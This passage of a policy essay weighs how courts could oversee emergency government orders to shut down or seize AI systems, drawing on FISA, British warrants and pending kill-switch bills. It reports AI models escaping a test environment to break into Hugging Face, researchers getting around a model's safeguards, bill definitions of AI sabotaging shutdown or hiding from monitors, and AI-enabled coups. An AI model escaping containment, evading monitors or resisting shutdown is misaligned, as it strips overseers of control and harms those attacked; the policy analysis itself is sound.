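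- describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it;
- find that using it was necessary to promote national security;
- state that its use would not violate the Constitution or federal law;
- conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The president would notify congressional committees shortly after signing and keep them informed of serious failures. Deeks would apply the rule to tools that pose a significant risk of killing people or could badly damage foreign relations if revealed. If Congress thought this took too much of the president's time, Cabinet members could sign instead. She expects the requirement to make officials and lawyers from several agencies debate each use before it starts.

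Her proposal covers the government's own AI, not orders against somebody else's. In the foreign data center case, it would apply if the agency used an autonomous program that chose its own targets inside the network. The president would then sign both a covert action finding and an AI Determination. If human operators did the work with ordinary tools, the finding would be enough. Neither document would need a judge's approval. This arrangement suits decisions about benefits and risks better than having a judge apply a legal standard.

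Deeks expects little from the courts. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she writes that judges largely defer to the executive on national security, and that AI makes secret decisions harder to check because even the officials using a system may not understand its advice. In her 2025 book of the same name, she expects FISA court judges to play a small role by asking about an AI tool's training data and error rates when the government relies on the tool in a surveillance application.

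In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) doubts that the judges would ask for all this unless Congress made the government provide it. She also sees a problem with the covert action model, which assumes separate operations that can be reported one at a time, whereas a military AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions. An AI emergency action fits the model better in this respect, since an official has to order a shutdown, a seizure or an attack, and it happens at a definite time. But Patel also questions whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to evaluate technical information, and that concern applies just as much to an emergency briefing.

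Deeks still favored this approach in 2026. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she recommended building on existing procedures because people agree on those more easily than on what AI may be used for. O'Keefe would go further and require the executive to get Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Legislators could then refuse, a power they lack over covert action. This could work for a system that an agency plans to use for years, but Congress could hardly debate and vote on a secret attack planned for the same night.

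## Would a court be fast enough in an AI emergency?

A judge on call could probably rule on an urgent AI case within a few hours if the government had its evidence ready. Preparing the evidence usually takes much longer than ruling on it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attack had been over for a week before the developer realized its agents were responsible.

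### How long approval takes

The FISA court normally asks for a draft application seven days before considering it, but much of the delay occurs earlier, within the FBI and the Justice Department. In the Carter Page case, agents went back to the FBI's lawyers on the day they received Christopher Steele's reports. A judge signed the first order 32 days later, and the court's notice period can account for only about a week of that time.

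Mike McConnell, then the Director of National Intelligence, told the El Paso Times in August 2007 that seeking a court order for one telephone number took about 200 hours of staff work. He was defending a law that let the government skip individual orders for many foreign targets, so he had a reason to choose a high figure. But even half that would take five people two and a half working days.

Judges can move much faster. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court cited a jurisdiction where judges had signed emailed warrants and returned them to the police in less than 15 minutes. Royce Lamberth, the FISA court's presiding judge in 2001, recalled approving several surveillance requests from his car on 11 September while stuck near the Pentagon.

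Those judges were handling familiar kinds of requests. A judge in an AI emergency might have to decide whether network records linked an intrusion to a particular system. The court would need security-cleared technical experts on call as well as judges, and a secure way for all of them to read the evidence at night.

### Emergency authorizations after September 2001

Until the September 11 attacks, Attorneys General seldom used their emergency power to start surveillance before applying to the FISA court. In March 2003 John Ashcroft told the Senate that the government had made more than 170 emergency authorizations, over three times the total for the previous 23 years. The earlier average was therefore no more than two or three a year.

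Much of the increase was probably justified, since the FBI suddenly had many more terrorism leads to follow. In December 2001, Congress had also made the power easier to use by extending the deadline for applications. But the increase shows how quickly an exception can become routine in a crisis. An AI emergency court might receive nearly every case after officials had acted.

### Britain's urgent warrants

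British law sets a shorter deadline. For most intelligence warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. In an urgent case, the warrant takes effect at once, and the commissioner must rule by the end of the third working day after the day it was issued.

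If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner can also order it to destroy what it collected.

Counting in working days can make the wait much longer than it sounds. A warrant issued on the Friday before a Monday public holiday can run until the end of the following Thursday, almost as long as FISA allows. A court for AI emergencies should count in hours, because an AI system runs just as fast at weekends.

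The British commissioners also review whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, questions FISA judges mostly leave to officials. Judges can evidently consider those questions under a short deadline. But the British warrants cover surveillance and hacking to obtain information, not the shutdown of a company's AI system.

### Finding out whose system it is

The Hugging Face attack lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more advanced model still in internal testing. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems.

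OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. The timeline below shows what an official could have asked a judge to approve at each stage.

| Date | What happened | What a judge could usefully have approved |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Access to records that might identify the attacker, if an official knew of the attack |
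| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it | The same records, now with better evidence |
| 20 July | OpenAI identified its own agents and moved to contain them | A shutdown order naming OpenAI, had it refused to act |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | The same order, with OpenAI's admission as evidence |

Even a judge who could rule in five minutes would not have stopped this attack. An application for a shutdown order has to name a system or a company, and apparently nobody could do that until a week after the attack ended. By then OpenAI was already acting, so the government had little reason to seek an order.

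A fast court might have helped to trace the agents. Between 11 and 20 July, investigators could have used court orders to demand records from any internet or cloud companies whose machines the agents had passed through. Judges already issue such orders in criminal cases. If the records had led to OpenAI on 14 July, the company would have learned about its agents six days sooner.

In another emergency, a victim might recognize the attacking system immediately because its commands came from the developer's known servers, and the developer might deny everything. The court's speed would then matter much more. If the danger instead built slowly, as with the Seattle engineer copying model weights over several weeks, officials would have time for an ordinary application.

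### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the House introduced a shutdown bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to limit or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not a judge.

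A covered incident could be:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

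Because the incident must already have happened, officials could not act on a prediction alone, but they would not always have to wait for physical damage. A system that disobeyed its operator while working with power station controls could meet the loss-of-control definition before any power was lost. The bill is less clear about deliberate misuse. If the operator had told the system to attack the power stations, the attack would be a goal the operator intended, so it might not count as a loss of control.

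A developer that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for that court to rule. Defying an emergency order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

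FISA's emergency rule requires the government to take its own emergency decision to a judge, even if the target never learns of it, but under the bill a judge would examine the order only if the developer went to court. A large developer with a valuable product probably would, but a company that depended on government contracts might choose not to.

The bill would also make a secret shutdown difficult. The developer would have to tell the system's users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable. The secretary would have to report every order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

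The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", while this breach began during a test. The bill also covers systems that companies offer to outsiders, but OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The government could argue that the agents had left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems, but it would have to do so during an emergency.

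Developers would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If that rule had covered the July attack, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to tell the department. A two-hour court hearing would add little to a delay that long.

The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress began in January, when he would become chair of the House Democratic caucus.

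### Other shutdown proposals

California has a similar plan with a shorter reporting deadline. Its Government Operations Agency recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when companies refused to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

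California's recommendations give courts a clearer role than the federal bill does. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and could use only the least restrictive measure that would work, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An emergency order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to withdraw the order when the immediate danger passed, and the state's emergency office would investigate afterwards. The legislature would have to pass a law before any of these rules applied.

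On 19 November three members of the House outlined a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It also promises due process but does not mention courts. The sponsors were still writing the bill at the time.

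Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

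Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were debating whether to involve federal courts when the government wanted to block the release of an unsafe model. Companies would be able to challenge the decision in court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. It is easier to hold a court hearing before blocking a release than before stopping an attack, because developers usually plan releases weeks ahead.

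### Export controls on Anthropic

The federal government has already restricted AI models quickly without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department acted after learning of a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let them get the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them.

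The controls barred access only by foreign nationals. But Roll Call reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone, saying it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Nothing in Roll Call's account suggests that a judge took part. Companies also have limited ways to challenge such export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for judicial review of agencies. Companies can still raise constitutional objections.

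Even a short hearing might have helped in this episode. A judge who asked Anthropic how it would carry out the order could have learned within minutes that restricting foreigners' access would cut off Americans too. The Commerce Department may have known this and gone ahead anyway, but a judge could have made it say so and perhaps explain why a narrower measure would not work.

### One night under four designs

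Suppose an American company's AI system is breaking into power stations. Grid operators notice the intrusions at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. Government analysts trace them to the system by midnight, and at 12:15 a.m. the company refuses to shut it down. By 6 a.m. the system will control enough equipment to cut off a city's power. Once an order takes effect, engineers need 45 minutes to carry it out.

The times are invented, but they allow a comparison of four ways to check the decision:

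| Design | Order takes effect | System off | Deadline for a judge's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prior approval on the FISA court's normal schedule | Wednesday of the following week | A week too late | Before the order |
| Duty judge who rules within hours | 5 a.m. Wednesday | 5:45 a.m. Wednesday | Before the order |
| Action first, with 48 hours to apply and 24 more for a ruling | 12:15 a.m. Wednesday | 1 a.m. Wednesday | 12:15 a.m. Saturday |
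| Notice to legislators within 48 hours | 12:15 a.m. Wednesday | 1 a.m. Wednesday | None |

Full prior approval is too slow for a fast-moving AI emergency, although the FISA court can shorten its notice period. It suits action against slower dangers, such as seizing model weights from a company that is not about to use them.

In the second design, government lawyers spend two hours and 45 minutes writing the application. The judge spends two hours reading it, questioning an analyst and hearing the company's lawyer over a secure link. The system is shut down with 15 minutes to spare. If the analysts had needed until 2 a.m. to trace the attack, the judge would have ruled at 7 a.m., after the power failed.

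Better preparation could save as much time as removing the judge. If the lawyers had a standard form that took only 45 minutes to fill in, the judge could rule at 3 a.m. This is a good reason to rehearse such applications before an emergency.

The third design turns the system off almost five hours sooner than the second, but it is weaker if the analysts are wrong. For example, attackers might have stolen a customer's password and be using an ordinary account, in which case suspending that account would be enough. With a duty judge, the company might be able to show this from its records at four in the morning. If officials act first, the company and all its customers could lose the system until Saturday.

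The fourth design is just as fast. The legislators might learn of the mistake by early Friday and could press the president to reverse it, but they could not order anyone to turn the system back on. The company could sue if it knew who had ordered the shutdown, but otherwise no judge would have to review the decision.

### Can the court undo a mistake?

Acting before a judge approves works reasonably well for surveillance because, if the judge later refuses, FISA restricts how officials may use the information they gathered.

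A judge who rules after a shutdown has less to take away from the government. If the government wanted to stop the system for two days, it has already done so by the time the judge rules. The judge can still order the system back on, which protects the company from further losses. To make officials more careful, a law could require the responsible agency to pay compensation for wrongful orders out of its own budget.

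A later ruling could not restore a hospital's only copy of its records or a data center that the government had destroyed, and compensation would not undo a foreign government's retaliation. Under the rule, a court might review the most damaging actions only when it could no longer change the outcome.

A calculation shows how much reversibility matters. Let *p* be the chance that the government has the wrong target, *q* the chance that a judge would notice, *W* the loss from acting against the wrong target, and *r* the share of that loss that a later ruling could prevent or repair. Assume the judge is equally likely to notice a mistake before or after the action. Compared with later review, prior approval then avoids an expected loss of *p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *W*. Waiting for the judge adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*, where *H* is the expected harm from the real attacker during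 the delay.

Suppose *p* is 10%, *q* is 50%, *W* is $200 million and *H* is $5 million. Waiting then costs $4.5 million. If a later ruling could prevent or repair 90% of the loss from a mistaken shutdown, prior approval saves only $1 million, so officials should act first. If they plan to destroy the target and none of the loss can be repaired, prior approval saves $10 million, so they should wait.

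Officials could not know these numbers during an emergency, and putting a price on deaths or a war is even harder. If *H* were $20 million, they should act before a judge rules even when the damage would be permanent. Still, the calculation supports different rules for different actions. A law could let officials disconnect a system for a day or two before a judge ruled, but require a duty judge's approval before they wiped its files or damaged its equipment.

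Officials might abuse such a rule by calling a destructive operation temporary. They might also intend to restore a system but fail because an abrupt shutdown corrupted its data. The law would therefore have to require evidence that the system could be restored, such as a tested backup. The government would rarely have that evidence for a foreign data center. Disconnecting the data center could also warn its operators, who might copy the system elsewhere before a judge approved further action.

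### Orders approved in advance

A court could save time by approving some orders before an emergency. For example, a judge could authorize the government to cut a named AI system's internet access for 24 hours if two independent sets of records showed that it was entering a power station's controls. The developer could argue against the order months ahead, with its own experts, and practice carrying it out. During the emergency, officials would only have to confirm that the condition had been met.

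The Supreme Court has allowed a limited version of this for searches. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), it upheld a warrant that police could use only after a package of illegal material arrived at a house. But the judge must have probable cause to believe that the triggering event will happen. The government could rarely show this for an AI system that had done nothing wrong. Congress would have to create a new kind of order, and a court might object that Article III does not allow it to rule on a hypothetical dispute.

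Section 702 is a partial precedent for a standing shutdown order, because judges approve rules that officials then apply without asking again. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, a separate program, also ran under rules set by the court, and the agency broke them. Until early 2009 it checked new records against thousands of numbers that did not meet the court's test, and the court did not know. Under a shutdown order, officials would likewise decide for themselves whether the condition had been met, so a judge would need to review that decision within a day or two.

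Vague conditions would make the problem worse. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post from November 2026, criticizes California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" for relying on judgment rather than measurement. It also argues that a company must test how it would shut down a system and find out what else would stop working. The AI Kill Switch Act would help with the shutdown test by making large developers keep the technical ability to stop their systems.

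Precise conditions also carry a risk, because attackers might learn them. Someone could send an attack through a rival's AI system to get the government to disable it. Attackers could also keep their own system just below the threshold. The court could keep the conditions secret from the public, but the developer's engineers would have to know at least some of them to prepare for the order.

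## Would a court be independent enough in an AI emergency?

A president could not easily punish or replace the judges of an AI emergency court. But the president's officials would supply most of the evidence, carry out the court's orders and control who could read its rulings. The court's independence would depend on those arrangements, and also on who picked the judges, who could explain the technology and who could make the executive obey.

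### Who picks the judges

The Chief Justice alone assigns judges to the FISA court. Nobody has to confirm his choices, and he doesn't have to explain them. In July 2013 the New York Times analyzed every assignment since 1978. Republican presidents had appointed 86% of Chief Justice John Roberts's choices to the federal bench, compared with 66% of his two predecessors' choices. Half of Roberts's choices had once worked for the executive branch, compared with 39% of his predecessors' choices.

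Critics argue that one person should not shape a whole court, especially a secret one, and that former government lawyers may trust the government too readily. But the figures on the judges' backgrounds don't show how they ruled. Roger Vinson, a Republican appointee, refused to renew a mass interception order in 2007, and John Bates, also a Republican appointee, ruled against part of Section 702 in 2011. Roberts has since chosen several Democratic appointees, including James Boasberg and Rudolph Contreras, who led the court from 2020 to 2023.

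Life tenure protects the judges once they are on the court. MLex reports that President Trump said Boasberg should be impeached over an immigration case and that Roberts issued a statement defending the judge. Boasberg kept his job. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that reviews surveillance programs, had no such protection. Trump fired members of the board, leaving one member, a former appointee of his, according to *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Wyden calls the firings illegal.

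Approval by an official inside the executive is even weaker. Since 2024 the FBI's deputy director has had to approve searches of Section 702 data for information about politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects. In an April letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) described the last two people in that post as partisans and wrote that such searches had more than tripled in a year. The Justice Department's inspector general had urged the FBI to keep a spreadsheet of all requests, including any the deputy director turned down, but the FBI refused, citing a lack of resources.

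Several proposals from 2013 would have changed how FISA judges are chosen. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the chief judge of each federal circuit to pick one judge. A review group set up by President Obama suggested dividing the appointments among the Supreme Court justices. Representative Adam Schiff proposed that the president nominate the judges and the Senate confirm them. The judiciary opposed any change, arguing that the Chief Justice was best placed to know who was suitable.

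Having the circuits' chief judges choose the members looks like the best of these options for an AI emergency court. It would spread the choice among about a dozen people, most of whom became chief judges by seniority, so nobody could plan the court's political balance. Schiff's proposal would add public hearings but let a president choose the judges who would rule on his own secret requests.

Briefed legislators are also independent in that a president cannot dismiss them, but those in his party may need his support to win their next primary. Some still challenge his administration. *Classified hearing erupted in frustration* (Perez and Lyngaas, 2026) describes a closed Senate hearing in which officials refused for two hours to say whether Trump wanted Section 702 renewed. Two Republicans, committee chairman Tom Cotton and John Cornyn, pushed for an answer but could not get one.

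### Who supplies the facts

In the earlier example, the agency says the American company's AI system is breaking into power stations, and the company denies it. A judge should not treat either as neutral. The agency may have blamed the wrong system or may want the company's technology, while the company would lose revenue and might face lawsuits if it admitted fault. Each also holds evidence that the other lacks. The agency has intelligence reports, and the company has records of what its system was doing.

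Hearing both sides helps only if the company is willing to oppose the government. Wyden points out that Section 702 relies partly on technology companies to challenge the government on behalf of their users, and he doubts that large companies now trying to please the administration would do so. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department shows that at least one developer will go to court, but the company was defending its own business rather than a customer's.

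A court could rely less on both sides by getting the logs itself. Logs are the automatic records of what a computer did and when. It might work like this:

1. The judge orders the power companies, the internet provider and the AI developer to preserve their logs.
2. Each sends a copy straight to an expert who works for the court, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.
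3. The expert checks whether the logs agree.

Suppose a power company's logs record a command arriving at 6:02 p.m. from one of the developer's network addresses. The developer's logs should record its system sending that command. If they do, two organizations with different interests have confirmed the same event. If they don't, somebody may have altered the developer's logs, or an attacker may have disguised where the command came from. Either way, the judge learns something the agency's summary might have left out.

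Even with access to the logs, the expert could not check everything. A digital fingerprint can show that a log has not changed since it was copied, but not that it was accurate to begin with. An AI system that had taken over a machine might be able to write false entries. In one night, the expert could read only a small part of the material and would have to choose what to look for. Some of the government's best evidence might come from a secret source that the expert could not examine.

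### Who explains the technology

Judges often have to apply old laws to technology that didn't exist when those laws were passed. At the conference where Boasberg defended the FISA court, another federal judge, Allison Burroughs, gave the example of phone location data. Judges had no specific statute for it, so they had to work from a law about recording the numbers dialed on a landline. In an AI emergency, a judge would also need someone to explain from a log whether a system had acted on its own, followed a customer's instructions or responded to someone using a stolen password.

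The court could appoint a technical amicus, and there is some evidence that amici help. The government searches Section 702 data to vet people who want to travel to the United States. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), an amicus warned the court that this could reveal the identities of Americans, and the court then limited what the NSA could pass on. The article supports the program and expresses concern that the limits go too far. Even if they do, the amicus drew attention to a consequence of the system's design. But the court set those limits during a yearly review, and an amicus called on short notice in an emergency might know nothing about the AI system involved.

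Permanent experts on the court's staff would already know the major AI systems and could rehearse with their developers. In a similar arrangement, Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 set up a panel to advise the country's surveillance commissioners on technology, and requires agencies to give the commissioners the documents and system access they need. In the United States, the 2002 judgment in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft gave three software experts long-term access to the company's source code and staff. The government chose one expert, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third.

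The same arrangement could work for AI developers, but independent experts might be hard to find. Many people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, own shares in them or hope to work there. Others work for intelligence agencies. A court could require experts to sell their shares and wait before taking a job with a company they had examined, though that would make recruitment harder. The court would also need more than one expert on call, since a judge who depends on a single adviser has little way to notice that adviser's mistakes.

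Whether a surveillance safeguard applies can depend on a technical detail, as it did with a recent FBI search tool. Agents who search Section 702 data for an American's messages must record a reason and get approval. The FBI also had a dropdown menu that let agents narrow existing search results to particular people, some of them American. Officials did not at first treat this as a separate search, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, but the Justice Department later decided that it was.

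In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI was using a filter without counting the searches or getting the required approvals. The department told the court and shut the tool down in early 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). A judge who did not know about the filter could not have asked whether using it counted as a search, but an expert who had used the software might have noticed it.

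### Who controls publication

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court ruled on similar filters, in an opinion the executive still hasn't released to the public. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement for these searches, summarized reports by the New York Times and the Washington Post. By those accounts, the FBI kept using another filter after the first was shut down, and the NSA and the CIA had similar tools. The judge ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools but let collection continue.

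IBTimes UK, The American Prospect and EPIC between them give these dates for what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | A government fact sheet credited the FBI with 98.9% compliance on searches for Americans |
| 9 April | The New York Times reported the court's ruling |
| 30 April | The Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders promised to seek publication of the opinion within 15 days |
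| July | Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected release before the legal deadline |
| 13 September | The 180-day deadline to release the opinion or an unclassified summary passed |
| 26 October | Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded its release, along with a written explanation by 6 November naming the officials responsible |
| 24 November | EPIC sued to obtain the opinion |

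WIRED found that none of seven government fact sheets issued in March mentioned the court's findings, according to IBTimes UK. The senators accused the administration of trying to get Section 702 renewed while keeping Congress and the public "in the dark". There is no public sign that the senators received the explanation they requested.

The administration has given no public reason for missing the deadline, and the White House, ODNI and the Justice Department did not answer WIRED's questions. Officials have legitimate secrets to protect, including which tools analysts use. The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was appealing, and no outcome is public. The department might argue that a filter retrieves nothing new because it only sorts messages an earlier search had already found. An appeal could explain why officials wanted to wait, but an unclassified summary of the ruling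 would have met the law's requirement.

Some legislators could read the opinion, though the public could not. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, announced on 16 April that he had read it and would vote against renewing Section 702, in a post reprinted in The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026). Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for the opinion to be published. But Cotton objected when Wyden tried to require its release as part of a short extension of the program, so the executive remained free to ignore the request.

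The judges themselves have not always wanted publication. In 2007 the court refused the ACLU's request to release rulings on the warrantless surveillance program, as ABA Journal's *In Rare Public Opinion, US Spy Court Keeps Prior Rulings Secret* reported. In 2013 a FISA judge began moving toward publishing some opinions on business records. The Justice Department replied that it wanted to keep one entirely secret, according to Techdirt's *Feds* (2013). A redacted version of that opinion came out in 2014.

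The department has since argued that only the executive may release classified opinions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the ACLU's challenge on this point in 2021. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissented. Reason's *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret* notes that Gorsuch was skeptical of the government's claim that courts have no power here.

After a secret shutdown order in an AI emergency, companies other than the developer would not know how the court had interpreted the law. An agency could cite the secret ruling against a second developer that had no chance to contest it. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the judge to write a short public summary on the day of the ruling and letting the judge, rather than the agency, decide whether to delay its publication.

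### Do judges defer to the government in a crisis?

Judges with secure jobs and good evidence might still approve too much because they are afraid of wrongly refusing. A judge who does so could share the blame for a blackout, whereas few people might ever hear of a wrongful approval.

In 2005 Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal published a large statistical study of this problem, *The Supreme Court During Crisis*. They examined the Supreme Court's civil rights and civil liberties decisions over about six decades, beginning with the Second World War. To isolate the effect of war, they compared wartime cases with otherwise similar peacetime cases.

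They found that during wars and other international crises, the justices were substantially less likely to side with people who claimed their rights had been violated. This effect appeared in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals, but they found no evidence of it in cases about the war itself. They suggested that in war cases the justices ask whether the president and Congress followed the proper process, rather than weighing rights against security.

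If that explanation is right, an AI emergency court might readily approve an order that fell within a broad statute but look much harder at one that Congress had not authorized. In 1952, for example, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him that power.

But the study is weak evidence about a secret court. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, and both the cases people bring and those it accepts may change during a war. There were far fewer war cases than ordinary ones, so a real effect would have been harder to detect. The justices also hear both sides, usually months or years after the event, whereas an emergency judge might hear one side for an hour during the attack.

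A count of outcomes can also miss whether the government withheld evidence from the court. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu for defying the army's order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The army had claimed that people there were signaling to enemy ships. Justice Department lawyers knew that other agencies had found no support for this but did not clearly tell the justices. A federal court overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because of the withheld evidence.

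### Who can make the executive obey

A court depends on other people to carry out its orders. Truman returned the steel mills on the day the Supreme Court ruled against him, although he thought the ruling was wrong. The case was public, the companies were demanding their property back, and defiance would have been obvious.

Boasberg had more trouble in March 2025, when he ordered the government to bring back planes carrying Venezuelan deportees, but the planes went on to El Salvador. The government denied disobeying him, and the Supreme Court later lifted his order because the deportees' lawyers had sued in the wrong place. In April he found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt. An appeals panel threw out that finding in August and halted a renewed inquiry in December. The public could follow this dispute because the deportees had lawyers and the hearings were open.

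FISA preserves the court's power to enforce its own orders, so a judge could threaten an official with fines or jail. But the US marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department. A president can also pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff, in 2017.

Companies may be easier to influence than officials. The government needs a developer's engineers to carry out a shutdown and a cloud company to close an account. If the law made companies pay for damage when they obeyed an order without a judge's signature, their lawyers would insist on seeing one. But telephone companies helped with President Bush's surveillance program for years without FISA court orders, and in 2008 Congress protected them from the resulting lawsuits. Companies that expected the same protection might obey an order no judge had signed. An agency that used its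 own staff to attack a foreign data center would not need a company's help.

### Officials who use the emergency to take power

The hardest case is when the people asking for the order are the danger. Suppose a president's aides expect to lose an election in three weeks. They ask for a secret order to seize a leading AI model and hand it to an agency run by a loyal ally. They claim the model is attacking power stations, but they want to use it to spy on their opponents and spread false stories about them.

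A court could stop the crudest version of this plan. The judge would probably refuse a request that contained no technical evidence, covered every AI company or had no end date. If the statute allowed only a shutdown, the judge could not approve handing the model to another agency. Someone would also have to swear to the facts, and an honest official might resign instead, as Justice Department officials threatened to do in 2004.

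A careful lie would be much harder to stop. The aides could have someone attack a power station through an ordinary customer account on the developer's system. The power company's and the developer's logs would then be genuine and would match. The court's expert could confirm that the system had sent the commands but might not discover who controlled the account before the judge had to rule. The aides could also time the attack to get the judge they wanted, since they would know who was on duty each week.

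A judge's approval might be only weak evidence that an application is honest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a court receives 100 applications, of which 90 are honest and ten are pretexts. The judge approves 95% of the honest ones, which is 85.5 on average, and eight of the pretexts. About 8.6% of approved applications are then pretexts, only slightly below the 10% among all applications. If independent logs and a hearing for the company cut the approved pretexts from eight to three, the share would fall to about 3.4%.

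The court's approval could even help the plotters. Engineers who would refuse a suspicious phone call from the White House might obey an order signed by a judge. The aides could also ask for several modest orders that each looked reasonable. One might restrict a company's system for two days, another renew the restriction, and a third give an agency temporary access to the weights. If different judges handled the orders, any one of them might not notice that together they gave the president control of the model.

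History gives some reason to doubt that judges would resist even visible abuse. In June 1975, Indira Gandhi's government in India declared an emergency and jailed many of her opponents without trial. Several of the country's High Courts held that prisoners could still challenge their detention, but the Supreme Court overruled them four to one in April 1976. The government later passed over the dissenter, Hans Raj Khanna, for chief justice. Unlike Indian judges, who must retire at a fixed age, American federal judges have life tenure. But a FISA judge who hopes for promotion to a higher court still needs a president's nomination.

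If the judge did refuse, the aides might go ahead anyway. A president who openly defied a court would risk protests, resignations and impeachment, but perhaps only the judge, a few court staff and the aides would know if he defied a secret ruling. The judge could demand an explanation or start contempt proceedings, but might break the law by telling a newspaper.

Resistance would then depend on the people asked to carry out the plan. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this protection, because leaders who can replace staff with obedient AI systems need fewer people to cooperate. In the example, the aides still need the developer's engineers to hand over the model. The engineers can refuse if they know that such an order must carry a judge's signature and can check with the court that it is real. Once the agency has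 the model, it may no longer need the help of anyone who would refuse.
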